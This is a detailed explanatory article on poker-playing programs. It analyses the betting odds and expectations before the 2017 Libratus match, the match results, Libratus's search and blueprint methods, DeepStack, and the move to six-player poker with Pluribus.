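These figures slightly overstate the chance the sites gave Libratus, because bookmakers build in a margin. Suppose a site offered 4 to 1 against Libratus and 1 to 6 on the humans, so that a $6 bet on the humans would win $1. Those odds imply probabilities of 20% and 85.7%, which add up to 105.7%, and the extra 5.7 points are the bookmaker's margin. Dividing by the total lowers Libratus's chance from 20% to 18.9%. Nobody reported the actual odds on the humans, so the exact correction is unknown, but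 a margin of this size changes the result by only about one percentage point.

Sandholm is the only source for the odds. Spice and Card Player both took them from him. Fortune, which published "4 or 5 to 1" the next day without saying where the figure came from, had just interviewed him. At the end of the first week he gave the odds as "at least 4:1" in Pittsburgh Magazine's *Inside the Ultimate Man vs. Machine Poker Match in Pittsburgh*. The only other report, IBTimes UK's *Is man or machine better at poker?*, says the early odds favoured the humans but gives no number. Sandholm had no obvious reason to invent the figures, though a win would look better if his program had started as the underdog.

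Sandholm didn't name the sites either. PokerShares, which the professional player Mike McDonald and his business partner Veron Lammers launched just before the match, took bets on it. According to PokerGO News, McDonald set the odds. The two men split the small bets, McDonald took most of the medium ones, and other backers covered what was left of the large ones. The site did not let Americans bet, which excluded most people who knew the program or the players personally. McDonald said the betting limits would become much larger after the launch. How much anyone staked on Libratus is unknown. If PokerShares was one of Sandholm's sites, its odds may have been closer to one expert's opinion than to the combined judgement of many bettors.

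What the odds imply also depends on what counted as a win, and no report gives the terms of the bets. Card Player's *Poker Bot Doubles Lead In Historic Match Against Top Human Players* explained that a side had to finish at least one standard deviation ahead to claim a "statistically significant" win, which two equally good sides would each do about 16% of the time. If a site paid out only on a win of that size, 5 to 1 would have been a fair price for a program exactly as good as its opponents. But the sites probably just meant finishing ahead in chips, since Sandholm clearly thought they expected Libratus to lose.

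### What the players and developers expected

Jason Les and Dong Kim had both played Claudico in 2015. Bjorn Li and Doug Polk, who finished first and second in that match, did not return, and Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou replaced them. The newcomers were not obviously weaker. Phil Galfond, a well-known professional, said in the university's announcement that each of the four would beat him "decisively".

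Spice's announcement, *Upping the Ante*, quoted Les as expecting a harder opponent than Claudico, but Les found the outcome hard to predict because the humans had improved as well. Professionals had spent the 20 months since the Claudico match studying with commercial programs that compute near-equilibrium play. For example, Les told Business Insider, in *Poker players are getting much better thanks to AI*, that players now often made their first-round re-raises 50% larger than before.

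"I don't know what to expect," Les said on 11 January. He compared Libratus to someone who had practised poker in Antarctica for years and was only now meeting other players. He told Aupperlee (2017), in *Rematch of brains vs. poker bots under way at Rivers Casino*, that it meant something to him "to know that a computer cannot defeat us", but that losing wouldn't be bad, since the research might help people in other ways. The next day he said he had no side bets on the match.

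Polk was more confident, and only he gave a reason that could be checked. He watched the first hands online, thought Libratus was using many of Claudico's strategies, and told Aupperlee that the humans would win again. He said Carnegie Mellon would have had to improve the program substantially to beat them, which was "just not that likely". The resemblance was poor evidence, though. According to Communications of the ACM, Sandholm and Brown had scrapped Claudico and started again, so two programs that both sometimes limped could still differ greatly in strength.

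Chou's early opinion is known only from his later comments. *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player* (Spice and Allen, 2017) reports that by 21 January he was saying the team had underestimated Libratus and had had "high hopes" for the first couple of days.

Few people publicly favoured the program. Craig Clark, the casino's general manager, said before the match that the odds "may favor the computer", though he was also promoting the event. Sandholm recalled on the Lex Fridman Podcast after the match that he had thought his team had "about a 50 50 shot". He had played Libratus the night before the match and told Aupperlee, "I got destroyed," but he is not a professional, and Claudico would probably have beaten him too.

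### From the 2015 result to a probability

Polk's argument depends on how much the program had improved. Claudico lost by 9.2 bb/100, with a standard error of about 5. Someone who had no opinion before that match should have used those figures as their estimate of the humans' edge and its uncertainty. If the program then gained D bb/100 on the humans, after allowing for the humans' own progress, Libratus would have a true edge of D − 9.2, which is negative if D is small.

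Luck adds more uncertainty. With a standard deviation of about 14 big blinds a hand, the standard error over 120,000 hands is about 4 bb/100. (The real match agrees: Sandholm and Brown (2017), in *Science AMA Series*, gave a p-value of 0.0002 for their win, which implies a standard error of about 4.) The two uncertainties combine to √(5² + 4²) = 6.4. If Libratus had gained 5 bb/100, it should still lose by 4.2 on average, and it would need luck or a mistaken 2015 estimate worth 4.2/6.4 = 0.66 standard deviations to finish ahead. That happens about 26% of the time. Other values of D give very different answers:

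| Gain on the humans since 2015 (bb/100) | Chance that Libratus finishes ahead |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 10 | 55% |
| 15 | 82% |
| 20 | 95% |

Odds of 4 to 1 or 5 to 1 correspond to a gain of between 3 and 4 bb/100, and even odds correspond to a gain of 9 bb/100.

The estimate also depends on what someone believed before the 2015 match. Someone who had thought the two sides were about equal, give or take 5 bb/100, would have averaged that belief with the result and put the humans' edge at 4.6 bb/100, give or take 3.5. If the AI then improved by only 5 bb/100, this person would give it a 53% chance of winning the rematch. Sandholm had called the 2015 match an even proposition, so he could put the rematch at 50-50 without expecting a spectacular improvement.

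The only earlier poker rematch, which Polaris played in 2008, would have been almost no help to a bettor estimating D. Polaris's result against professionals improved by about 4 bb/100 between its two matches, but the standard error was nearly 5, and the matches were limit poker, where margins are smaller.

Sandholm said publicly that the team had used around 15 million core hours to build Libratus, at least five times the 2 to 3 million used for Claudico. Nobody outside the team could estimate from this how many more big blinds Libratus would win. Spice's announcement also described a faster way of finding equilibria and a new method for the last part of a hand, where the professionals had spotted and exploited some of Claudico's bluffs. These were reasons to expect a large gain, though developers usually describe a new program as better than the old one.

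Sandholm and Brown's programs had also won the last two Annual Computer Poker Competitions. But in 2015, before Claudico lost, Carnegie Mellon University published Sandholm's caution that beating other programs didn't make a program the equal of human players. A later result might have been more useful to a bettor, but the team did not publish it until December 2017. Libratus beat Baby Tartanian8, the team's winning entry from early 2016, by 6.3 bb/100. If Baby Tartanian8 was at least as good as Claudico, and if an advantage over programs carried over to people, D was at least 6.3 before allowing for the humans' progress, and the chance was about a third.

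The best public evidence came from a rival laboratory at the University of Alberta, which released a paper in early January reporting that its program DeepStack had beaten professionals at heads-up no-limit. There were good reasons to discount this result. Michael Bowling conceded that the players Libratus faced were better than DeepStack's opponents, according to Financial Advisor's *A Computer Just Beat Poker Pros, Achieving a Major AI Milestone*. Sandholm and Brown complained that nobody had reported DeepStack beating any earlier program. DeepStack was also a different program from Libratus, so its win showed only that real-time search could work against people.

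The DeepStack news was still some evidence that Libratus could win. Suppose a bettor gave Libratus a 20% chance, or one chance of winning to four of losing, and thought such news was twice as likely to appear if no-limit programs had become good enough to win in Pittsburgh. The news would raise that to two chances of winning to four of losing, or 33%. Spice's report doesn't date the betting odds, so the sites may have set them before the paper came out.

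The 20% figure was low but defensible for someone who knew only the 2015 result, and harder to defend for someone who had read the DeepStack paper. Polk did not mention that paper in his remarks to Aupperlee, and neither did any of the reports of the odds. The low figure reflected a common belief, which Adam Kucharski, who wrote a book on the science of gambling, described after the match. He said no-limit had a reputation as "more of an art than a science" and was thought to be safe from machines for much longer.

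### How opinions changed during the match

Libratus led by $75,000 after the first day and $150,000 after the second. It also won the third day, and Sandholm recalled that the betting sites then had the match at 50-50. He took this as a sign that people have too much faith in other people. He said they had seen how good the top players were and found it hard to believe that a program could beat them until one did.

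The size of the move doesn't support him, if he remembered it correctly. Someone who began at 20% on the assumptions above would have expected Libratus to lose by 5.4 bb/100, give or take 5. After nearly 9,000 hands it was winning at 16.7 bb/100, but the standard error over so few hands is almost 15 bb/100, so the estimate should improve only to a loss of about 3.1 bb/100. Over the remaining 111,000 hands, a loss at that rate would come to 3,500 big blinds, more than twice Libratus's lead of 1,500. The uncertainty in that total is about 7,000 big blinds, which gives Libratus about a 39% chance of winning. A third day like the first two would raise that to almost exactly 50%. If the sites were too sceptical, their mistake was in the opening odds, because they seem to have responded sensibly to the results.

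The players reacted more strongly. By the end of the sixth day they had recovered to within $50,000 of Libratus, and Les recalled in *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* that they were "feeling really confident". After roughly 30,000 hands, though, a score that close was about as consistent with a true edge of 14 bb/100 for the humans as with one of 18 bb/100 for Libratus. That night they decided to re-raise with every hand in the first round of betting, which Kim said they would never do online. They lost heavily the next day, and Les and Kim admitted that some of it was bad luck.

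By Friday 20 January the humans were $460,000 behind with about 71,000 hands to play, and Polk had changed his mind. He told Card Player, for its article *World-Class Poker Machine Unleashes 'Absolute Devastation' On Poker Pros*, that their chance of winning was now under 10%. This was a good estimate. The humans needed to win back 4,600 big blinds, and the standard deviation from luck over 71,000 hands is about 3,700 big blinds, so they would recover that much about 11% of the time if the two sides were equally good. Polk by then thought that Libratus was playing better than Claudico had, so it made sense for his figure to be lower than 11%.

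He also noticed that by the sixth day Libratus had largely stopped limping and making minimum raises, and he assumed that its makers had tinkered with it. Chou thought instead that it "learns from us" and that any weakness the players found was gone the next day. Sandholm said that a supercomputer refined the strategy every night. The announcement had said that computing would continue during the contest, so the players had some warning that their opponent would change.

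On 26 January, after nearly 90,000 hands, Kim was the only one of the four still ahead. After losing that day's winnings, he wrote on Twitter, "i refuse to lose," according to Card Player's *Poker Pros Now Losing By Nearly 1 Million Chips Against Bot* (2017). Les, who was down more than $615,000, said that each day was harder than the last.

### Scoring the odds

The Brier score, a common way to grade probability forecasts, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Libratus won, so a 20% forecast of its victory scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and a 17% forecast scores 0.69. Sandholm's 50% forecasts for the Libratus and Claudico matches each score 0.25, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

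A score of 0.64 is bad, but it doesn't show that the sites were badly calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, which can only be judged over many forecasts. A forecaster whose 20% forecasts are perfectly calibrated will score 0.64 on about one in five of them and 0.04 on the rest. Their average is 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 they would get by always answering 50%.

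The win favours Sandholm's estimate over the sites', because a win is 2.5 times as likely at a true chance of 50% as at 20%. That is mild evidence, and a bettor with a good reason to prefer 20% could keep that estimate. If events that a bookmaker priced at 20% really happened 40% of the time, even a test on twenty of them at the usual 5% significance level would detect the error only slightly more than half the time.

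There have never been twenty matches like this one, but PokerShares set odds on many other events, including a heads-up match between Cate Hall and Mike Dentale in the same week. Its record on those could show whether McDonald was good at comparing poker players. It would be much weaker evidence of how well anyone could compare professionals with a program that had never played a professional in public.

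## The 2017 Libratus match and why the improvement was missed

Nobody is on record as expecting Libratus to win by as much as it did. On the last day, Noam Brown, who built it with Tuomas Sandholm, said he had expected it to have an edge over the humans, but not such a large one (Aupperlee 2017, *No bluff*). Betting sites had made it the underdog, at odds of 4 to 1 or 5 to 1.

### Twenty days in Pittsburgh

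The match ran from 11 to 30 January 2017. Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all specialists in heads-up no-limit, each played 30,000 hands, two tables at a time. The blinds, starting chips and mirrored deals were the same as in 2015. The total was raised from 80,000 hands in 2015 to 120,000 because 80,000 had not been enough to settle who was better.

The organisers guaranteed each player $20,000 of the $200,000 prize money. They divided the other $120,000 according to how far each player finished ahead of the last-placed player, so the payouts again did not depend on beating the program. Kim, who lost the least, received about $75,000.

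Carnegie Mellon gave the players the records of their hands every night. Sandholm and Brown also agreed that Libratus would ignore how long a human took to act, while the humans were free to interpret the program's timing. But the players didn't have the software that shows statistics on an opponent during online games. McAulay said in *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* that without it they could never be sure whether Libratus was really folding less.

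Libratus led from the first day to the last. The figures below come from Business Insider's *Humanity is making a comeback against AI in the ultimate poker showdown*, the South China Morning Post, Card Player, Aupperlee and the university:

| End of day | Hands played | Libratus's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | nearly 9,000 | $150,000 |
| 3 | | $193,000 |
| 4 | | $151,000 |
| 5 | about 23,000 | $159,000 |
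| 6 | about 28,000 | $50,500 |
| 9 | 49,240 | $459,154 |
| 10 | | $677,000 |
| 15 | nearly 90,000 | nearly $1,000,000 |
| 19 | over 115,000 | $1,560,000 |
| 20 | 120,000 | $1,766,250 |

The players recovered on days four and six, then lost heavily after deciding to re-raise with every hand. Libratus's final lead was 17,662 big blinds, or 14.7 bb/100. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, meaning that two equally good sides would finish this far apart about once in 5,000 matches. They admit that their calculation treats the hands as independent, which is not quite right because both sides changed their play during the match. But the result is nearly four standard errors from zero, so the conclusion does not depend on that assumption.

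All four players thought Libratus was getting better, and its win rate did rise, from 9.3 bb/100 over the first nine days to 18.5 over the rest. But the standard error of the difference is about 8 bb/100, so a program that never changed would produce a gap this large about one time in four. The players were also getting tired. McAulay described days of up to twelve hours, followed by a quick dinner, a study session and a couple of hours of sleep. By the last days, the players planned to get through the remaining hands quickly, and Kim said he had made a lot of big mistakes. Tiredness and haste probably account for some of the final margin.

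### The swing since 2015

The humans had beaten Claudico by 9.2 bb/100, so the result moved by 23.9 bb/100 in the AI's favor in 20 months. The combined standard error is 6.4, which gives a 95% interval for the true change of about 11 to 36 bb/100. Even the low end is about three times the gain of 3 or 4 bb/100 that the betting odds had implied.

The comparison is imperfect because two of the four humans were new. Kim and Les played in both matches, but their individual results are too noisy to help. Kim went from winning 3.5 bb/100 to losing 2.9, and Les went from losing 4.0 to losing about 30 with a day left to play. The standard error on each change is about 13, so both are consistent with the overall swing. If Les was right that professionals had improved, the program improved by more than the change in score.

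### The blueprint

Libratus's strategy had three parts. The first was a blueprint computed before the match in the same general way as Claudico's. Brown and Sandholm shrank the game from 10¹⁶¹ decision points to about 10¹² by limiting bet sizes and grouping similar hands, then solved the smaller game with a form of CFR.

Libratus's designers made its blueprint most detailed where the program would rely on it. In the first two betting rounds, the blueprint treated every hand separately and included many bet sizes, whereas Claudico had grouped hands from the second round onwards. The blueprint was much rougher later, sorting the 55 million possible hands in the third round into 2.5 million groups and the 2.4 billion in the fourth into 1.25 million. Libratus never played from that rougher part and used it only to estimate what each hand was worth.

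The solving method was also faster. In each simulated hand, one copy of the program tries every action open to it, while the other copy chooses at random in proportion to its regrets. Much of this effort goes on actions that are obviously bad, so the new version usually skipped them. Once an action's regret R fell below a negative threshold C, the program tried it only with probability

K / (K + C − R),

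where K is a positive constant. With made-up values of C = −1,000 and K = 100, the program would try an action with a regret of −2,000 about 9% of the time, and one with a regret of −11,000 about 1% of the time. Bad actions still get an occasional chance to redeem themselves.

Skipping lines of play that no sensible player would follow made the computation about three times faster, and Sandholm said that it also improved the resulting strategy. Hands in the same group have to share a strategy, and hands that could only arise through those lines no longer distorted it.

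The blueprint was still not measurably better than Baby Tartanian8, the team's own competition winner from early 2016. The raw blueprint lost to it by 8 mbb/game, with a 95% margin of error of 15. After the team removed actions that the blueprint chose only rarely, it won by 18, with a margin of 21.

### Search during play

The second part took over no later than the third betting round. From then on, Libratus computed a new, more detailed strategy for the situation it was in. Claudico had done this too, but only in the last round and with a method that *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) and other work in the field call "unsafe".

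*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates the problem with a coin game. The coin lands heads or tails, and only Anna sees it. She can sell it, which earns her $0.50 if it is heads and loses her $0.50 if it is tails. If she plays it instead, Ben guesses how it landed, and she loses $1 if he is right and wins $1 if he is wrong. Ben can also forfeit, which counts as a wrong guess.

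Ben should guess heads one time in four. Anna then earns the same from playing as from selling, whichever way the coin landed, and she averages zero. If the selling prices for heads and tails were swapped, he should guess heads three times in four. How often he should guess heads therefore depends on what Anna could have earned by selling, even though she has already turned that down by the time he guesses.

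Now suppose that Ben has a poor blueprint, in which he guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and forfeits otherwise. The same blueprint has Anna playing three quarters of her heads and half of her tails. The unsafe method assumes that she really does this, which makes the coin heads 60% of the time when she plays it. Ben's best reply to that is to guess heads every time. But Anna is free to change, and if she sells every head and plays every tail, she does better than she did against the blueprint:

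| Ben's strategy when Anna plays | Anna's best average |
|---|---|
| Blueprint | $0.50 |
| Unsafe method: always guess heads | $0.75 |
| Safe method: guess heads 5/8 of the time | $0.375 |
| Equilibrium: guess heads 1/4 of the time | $0 |

The safe method makes no assumption about how Anna has played. It starts from what each coin was worth to her when she played it against the blueprint: nothing for heads and $0.50 for tails. Ben then looks for a new strategy that gives her no more than this with either coin. He can't always guess heads, because tails would then earn her $1. He can guess heads anywhere from half to three quarters of the time, and one version of the method picks 5/8, which is as far as possible from both limits.

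Libratus went further by taking the opponent's mistakes into account. Against the blueprint, Anna gives up $0.50 whenever she plays a head, because she could have sold it. Ben can let her win that much back with heads and still be no worse off, so his safe range now includes the equilibrium, guessing heads one time in four. Sandholm described the same idea in poker terms, saying that if a human's error costs them $372, the program can risk giving back up to $372 while it looks for a better strategy. The program divides that amount among the situations where it might give money back, so that it doesn't risk the full amount in each one.

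In poker, the opponent's private hand takes the place of the coin. Libratus took the blueprint's estimate of what each possible hand was worth to the opponent, then looked for a strategy that made all of the hands worth as little as possible relative to those estimates. Brown and Sandholm proved that if the estimates are off by at most Δ, the resulting strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best strategy that changes only those later parts of the game.

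They also compared the methods on three cut-down poker games small enough to measure exploitability exactly. The unsafe method lowered it from 91 mbb/game to 6 in one game but raised it from 41 to 397 in another. The safe method lowered it by a factor of more than four in all three. Even so, Libratus used the unsafe method when a hand first reached the third round, because it often works well and needs less preparation, and used the safe method after that.

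"Nesting" was the change that mattered most against the professionals' favourite tactic. When an opponent bet an amount that was not on the program's menu, Libratus added that exact bet instead of rounding it, then solved the rest of the hand again. The new solution made sure that no hand did better with the unusual size than with the best bet on the menu. Libratus did this after every bet. In a small poker game with one bet size missing from the menu, a program that rounded was exploitable for 1,465 mbb/game, compared with 119 for one that used nested safe search.

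This search would have prevented both bad folds that Ganzfried described. Claudico folded its ace and four in the first round, but Libratus searched even in that round once no further betting was possible, so it would have used the true pot size. The other fold came in the third round, where Libratus always searched.

The search also removed the blocker problem, because it treated every hand separately. That made very large bets far more dangerous. Sandholm and Brown say that people mostly bet between half the pot and the whole pot and can manage one or two sizes at a time, while Libratus balanced about ten, from a tenth of the pot to twenty times the pot. Each hand, it also raised or lowered all its bet sizes together by a random amount of up to 8%, so the players kept facing new sizes.

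According to Sandholm in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, the players became more aggressive early in the hand, apparently to avoid the later rounds. This suggests that the program was strongest in those rounds.

### Overnight repairs

The first two rounds were a sensible place to attack because Libratus usually followed its blueprint there and still rounded unusual bets to the nearest size in it. Those sizes were closely spaced, so the rounding errors were smaller than Claudico's, but a player who found a gap could exploit it repeatedly, as the 2015 team had done.

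The third part of Libratus closed such gaps. Each evening it picked three first-round bet sizes, based on how often its opponents had used them and how far they were from the nearest size on the menu. It computed a response to each overnight on the supercomputer and added the responses that were ready by morning to the blueprint. Over the 19 nights of the match it could have added at most 57 responses.

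Like Chou, McAulay thought Libratus was adapting to the players, and he believed it stopped bluffing against anyone who called every bet. They were partly right, since the players' bets determined what the program repaired. But it did not analyze how they played their hands or look at their cards, even when a showdown revealed them. The new strategies were meant to work against any opponent. Brown and Sandholm mention one exception, a riskier kind of repair that assumed an opponent would use a particular bet size most of the time, and that Libratus used only against opponents who did.

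The published tests against Baby Tartanian8 separate the effect of the blueprint from that of the search, but no test isolates the effect of the repairs. The rise in Libratus's win rate is also too uncertain to show how much the repairs helped.

### How much computing it took

Published figures for Libratus's computing range from 3 million core hours to 25 million. They mostly agree once it is clear what each one counts. Brown and Sandholm, in *Libratus*, break down the largest:

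| Purpose | Core hours |
|---|---|
| Experiments and testing | 13 million |
| Computing the blueprint | 6 million |
| Search during the match | 3 million |
| Overnight repairs | 3 million |
| Total | 25 million |

Sandholm gave the figure of 15 million before the match, while the blueprint was still being computed. It is consistent with a partial total for the first two rows, which eventually reached 19 million. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Life Isn't Chess—Times Six* repeats it as the amount of computing used to develop the strategy.

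The 3 million figure comes from a later talk, Brown's *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*, which gives it as the core hours used for training, at a cost of about $100,000. It is probably the blueprint's 6 million core hours, halved to leave out idle cores. Each machine, or node, of the Bridges supercomputer had 28 cores, but Libratus used only 14 of them, and the larger figures seem to include the idle ones. The repairs, for example, ran day and night for 20 days on 196 nodes. Counting all 28 cores per node, that comes to 2.6 million core hours, close to the table's 3 million for the repairs.

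The same accounting explains why Libratus occupied about 600 of Bridges's 846 nodes. Four players each played at two tables, so eight games ran at once, and each game had 50 nodes for search. Those 400 nodes and the 196 for repairs add up to 596.

The comparison with Claudico's 2 to 3 million core hours is also misleading. Ganzfried wrote that Claudico's strategy took several months on 961 cores. Three to four months at that rate would account for the full 2 to 3 million, so the figure seems to leave out experiments. Libratus's blueprint alone took one to three times as many core hours as Claudico's strategy, though on newer processors.

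### DeepStack

Like Libratus, the Alberta group's DeepStack beat professionals that winter. It played 33 of them, from 17 countries, over the internet between 7 November and 12 December 2016. The International Federation of Poker helped to recruit the players. The Alberta group asked each of them to play 3,000 hands within four weeks and offered prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars to the best three.

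DeepStack solved the next part of the hand from scratch each time it had to act, without a blueprint. It used each solution for one action and then discarded it. Between actions it kept only the probability of each hand it might hold, given how it had played, and the value its opponent could expect with each possible hand. This was enough to search safely without rounding the opponent's bets.

It looked only a few actions ahead, then asked a neural network to estimate the value of every hand at that point. Moravčík and colleagues trained one network on 10 million random situations after the fourth shared card and another on a million situations after the third. They proved that if the network's errors stay below ε and the program runs T rounds of CFR each time it searches, its exploitability stays below

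k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. To play at a human pace, DeepStack considered only a few bet sizes, and the proof no longer holds with that shortcut. In return, one graphics card could choose an action in under five seconds.

DeepStack won 492 mbb/game over 44,852 hands, or 486 after AIVAT removed some of the luck. That is 49 bb/100, over three times Libratus's margin, but it doesn't show that DeepStack was the better program. Its professional opponents lost about two thirds as much as they would have by folding every hand, and only 11 of the 33 finished their 3,000 hands. DeepStack beat those 11 by 394 mbb/game, and its lead was statistically significant against all but the best of them, who lost an estimated 70 mbb/game.

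The players described themselves as professionals, and most were not heads-up specialists. Sandholm and Brown said that in December 2017 they offered the DeepStack team a match against Baby Tartanian8 and that the team refused.

Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020), in *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, later tried to settle the point by rebuilding DeepStack from its published description. They found that many of its human opponents had played far from sound strategy. Over 150,000 hands, their version lost to Slumbot, a strong program that does no search, by 63 mbb/game, with a standard error of 40, so the loss could be luck. A rebuilt program may also differ from the original, and Brown co-wrote the paper. But their main networks were more accurate than the ones the Alberta group had reported, so poor copying probably doesn't explain the loss.

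DeepStack's defenders can point to its result against the simple opponent that had won more than 3,000 mbb/game from leading competition programs. That opponent lost more than 350 mbb/game to DeepStack. Together with the other evidence, this suggests that DeepStack was hard to exploit but not clearly stronger in head-to-head play than the best programs without search.

For a forecaster, the dispute about its opponents matters less than the method. Two groups had independently found a way to search safely and respond to the exact size of any bet, and they finished working programs within a few weeks of each other. That is much more likely if Claudico lost in 2015 because of a specific fault that researchers had since learned to fix than if it lost because humans had some deep advantage.

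### Three explanations for the surprise

Computing power contributed to the jump mainly by letting Libratus search a whole round earlier than Claudico, and after every bet. The university encouraged the simplest explanation, that Libratus had more computing power. Bridges was 33 times faster than Blacklight, the machine behind Claudico, according to TOP500. But most of the blueprint's core hours went into a strategy that, on its own, could not beat a program from the year before, and DeepStack played without a supercomputer.

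Better search explains much more of the improvement. Adding it to the raw blueprint turned a loss of 8 mbb/game against Baby Tartanian8 into a win of 63, a gain of about 7 bb/100. Sandholm told Communications of the ACM that better algorithms in all three parts made the difference, but search is the only part with a large measured effect.

Seven is still well short of 24. Luck, tired players and Carnegie Mellon's unmeasured progress between Claudico and Baby Tartanian8 could each account for some of the rest. The test probably also understates the value of search against people, because Baby Tartanian8 did not look for weaknesses, whereas the professionals in 2015 deliberately exploited Claudico's rounding. Fixing the rounding should be worth more against opponents like that.

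The last explanation is that forecasters expected Claudico, the 2015 opponent, to return with only minor improvements. The bettors' odds and Doug Polk's remark that Libratus was using many of Claudico's strategies both fit this explanation. The mistake was partly excusable because the public record of progress was misleading. The Annual Computer Poker Competition limited each entry's storage and processing, and UC San Diego's *Carnegie Mellon "Baby Tartanian8" Pokerbot Sweeps Annual Competition* quotes Sandholm saying that, as a result, the 2016 entry could not do sophisticated real-time search. Baby Tartanian8 beat its two closest rivals by 12 and 24 mbb/game. The competition could show small improvements in blueprints, but not the improvement in real-time search that decided the 2017 match.

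A diligent reader might have found more. Brown and Sandholm say they posted a version of their paper on nested search on their websites in 2016 and submitted it to a workshop that October. Aupperlee reported that Brown posted a paper on the last day of the match and had kept the program's secrets until then. Both accounts could be true if the later version included more detail. Either way, DeepStack's paper was public by the time the match began, and it described a program that did not round bets.

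Reading these papers would have improved a forecast of who would win, but probably not of the margin. Brown and Sandholm knew their method and its result against Baby Tartanian8, yet Sandholm thought the match was about even and the size of the win surprised Brown. Results between programs had already misled them in the other direction. The program that won the 2014 competition became Claudico, which lost to people by 92 mbb/game. Libratus beat Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 winner, by 63 mbb/game, then beat people by 147.

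## Six-player hold'em: reasons to expect a long wait, and the Pluribus result

Libratus won at two-player poker. Its approach should work there because a theorem guarantees that an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does. The guarantee doesn't hold against more than one opponent, which is how most people play. In early 2017, theory therefore gave good reason to expect a long wait for a program that could beat professionals at a six-player table. Pluribus did so two and a half years later.

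### Equilibrium with more than two players

Hold'em has a Nash equilibrium for any number of players, but with three or more, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can still lose.

One problem is that the players may be following different equilibria. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players simultaneously pick points on a ring and want to be as far as possible from everyone else. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla pick hours on a clock face. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, such as 12-4-8 or 1-5-9. If Anna has 12-4-8 in mind, Ben 1-5-9 and Carla 2-6-10, they may end up at 12, 5 and 6. Each has played part of an equilibrium, but Ben and Carla are next to each other and either would gain by moving. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for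 the other.

An equilibrium player can lose even when there is no such confusion. In *Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agents*, Abou Risk and Szafron (2010) describe a game in which three players each put in one chip and secretly choose heads or tails. If all three match, they take their chips back. Otherwise, the two who match take back their chips and split the third player's. In one equilibrium, everyone chooses at random and breaks even on average.

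Now suppose Anna and Ben both start choosing heads every time. Carla, still choosing at random, gets her chip back when she picks heads and loses it when she picks tails, so she loses half a chip per round on average. The definition of equilibrium rules out only gains from changing alone, and neither Anna nor Ben could have gained that way. They gain because both of them changed, even if they never agreed to.

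Equilibria are also harder to find. Brown and Sandholm wrote in 2019 that nobody knew an efficient method even for two-player games in which one player's gain is not the other's loss. Three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard, because any such two-player game can be turned into one by adding a third player who makes no decisions and pays or receives whatever brings the total to zero.

CFR, the self-play method behind nearly every strong poker program, also loses its guarantee. It produces each player's average strategy over all rounds of self-play, and averaging can hide how the players' strategies varied together. In the coin game, for example, Anna's and Ben's strategies might both be heads in odd rounds of training and tails in even rounds. They would match every time, but someone who saw only their averages, half heads and half tails, would expect them to match in half of future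 rounds. This problem doesn't arise with a single opponent, because the hidden pattern is between opponents' strategies.

Abou Risk and Szafron ran CFR for 100 million rounds on each of two small three-player games. It came close to an equilibrium in a version of Kuhn's game with four cards, but not in a version of Leduc hold'em with eight cards and two rounds of betting. Three-player limit hold'em is far larger, with about 10²⁴ possible states by their count, a million times as many as the heads-up game.

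These difficulties set poker apart from the other games in which programs had beaten champions. Chess and Go have two players. The video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 involve hidden information, and Dota 2 has ten players, but the players form two sides, so a program can still aim for an equilibrium that protects it. In *A New A.I. Is Running the Table Against Poker Pros* (Kahn 2019), Brown gave this reason for thinking six-player poker was the harder challenge. In NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *No limit*, Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at New York University, called the step from two players to six "actually a big deal".

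### What people expected

Few people published forecasts about six-player poker in 2017 or 2018. The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers included a question about winning the World Series of Poker, but poker AI developers mostly talked about heads-up play.

Brown made the clearest forecast in February 2017, a few weeks after the Libratus match. He told Pempus, in *Poker Bot That Dominated Humans In Heads-Up Could Soon Win At Six-Max*, that the six-player game was "a little bit beyond the abilities of Libratus". He thought that with minor improvements a program could be beating humans at it "within two years", or by February 2019. In a later talk, Brown dated Pluribus's games against five professionals to June 2019, about four months later than he had forecast.

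His predicted date was more accurate than his reasons for it. He said that the techniques in Libratus already worked well with more players and that the real problem was measuring the result. With one program and five humans at a table, the humans might help each other, deliberately or not, and a program playing a perfect equilibrium could still lose. He thought it was "not really feasible" to establish in such a game whether the program was better. In fact, the search method needed a major change, and measurement was manageable because of AIVAT, a correction for luck that had appeared two months before he spoke.

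Sandholm's view sounds very different, but he gave it after the Pluribus result. "I never would have imagined we would reach this in my lifetime," he said in Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, published the week Pluribus was announced. According to the article, after the Libratus match he had not believed that a program could do as well against more opponents.

This is a recollection, and he had used almost the same words about heads-up no-limit just after Libratus won, so the phrase may express his delight more than any forecast he once held. If the recollection is accurate, the two people who had just built Libratus disagreed by decades about what could come next, and the doctoral student was nearly right. Neither settled the matter in public at the time. In December 2017 a member of the public asked Sandholm and Brown whether they planned to add players and whether Libratus would play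 DeepStack, and they answered only the second question.

### Signs that the methods would carry over

By then, programs built with CFR had been winning at three-player limit hold'em for years. Abou Risk and Szafron entered two in the three-player event of the 2009 Annual Computer Poker Competition, and the programs took first and second place. Their work showed that CFR could produce strong play without reaching an equilibrium.

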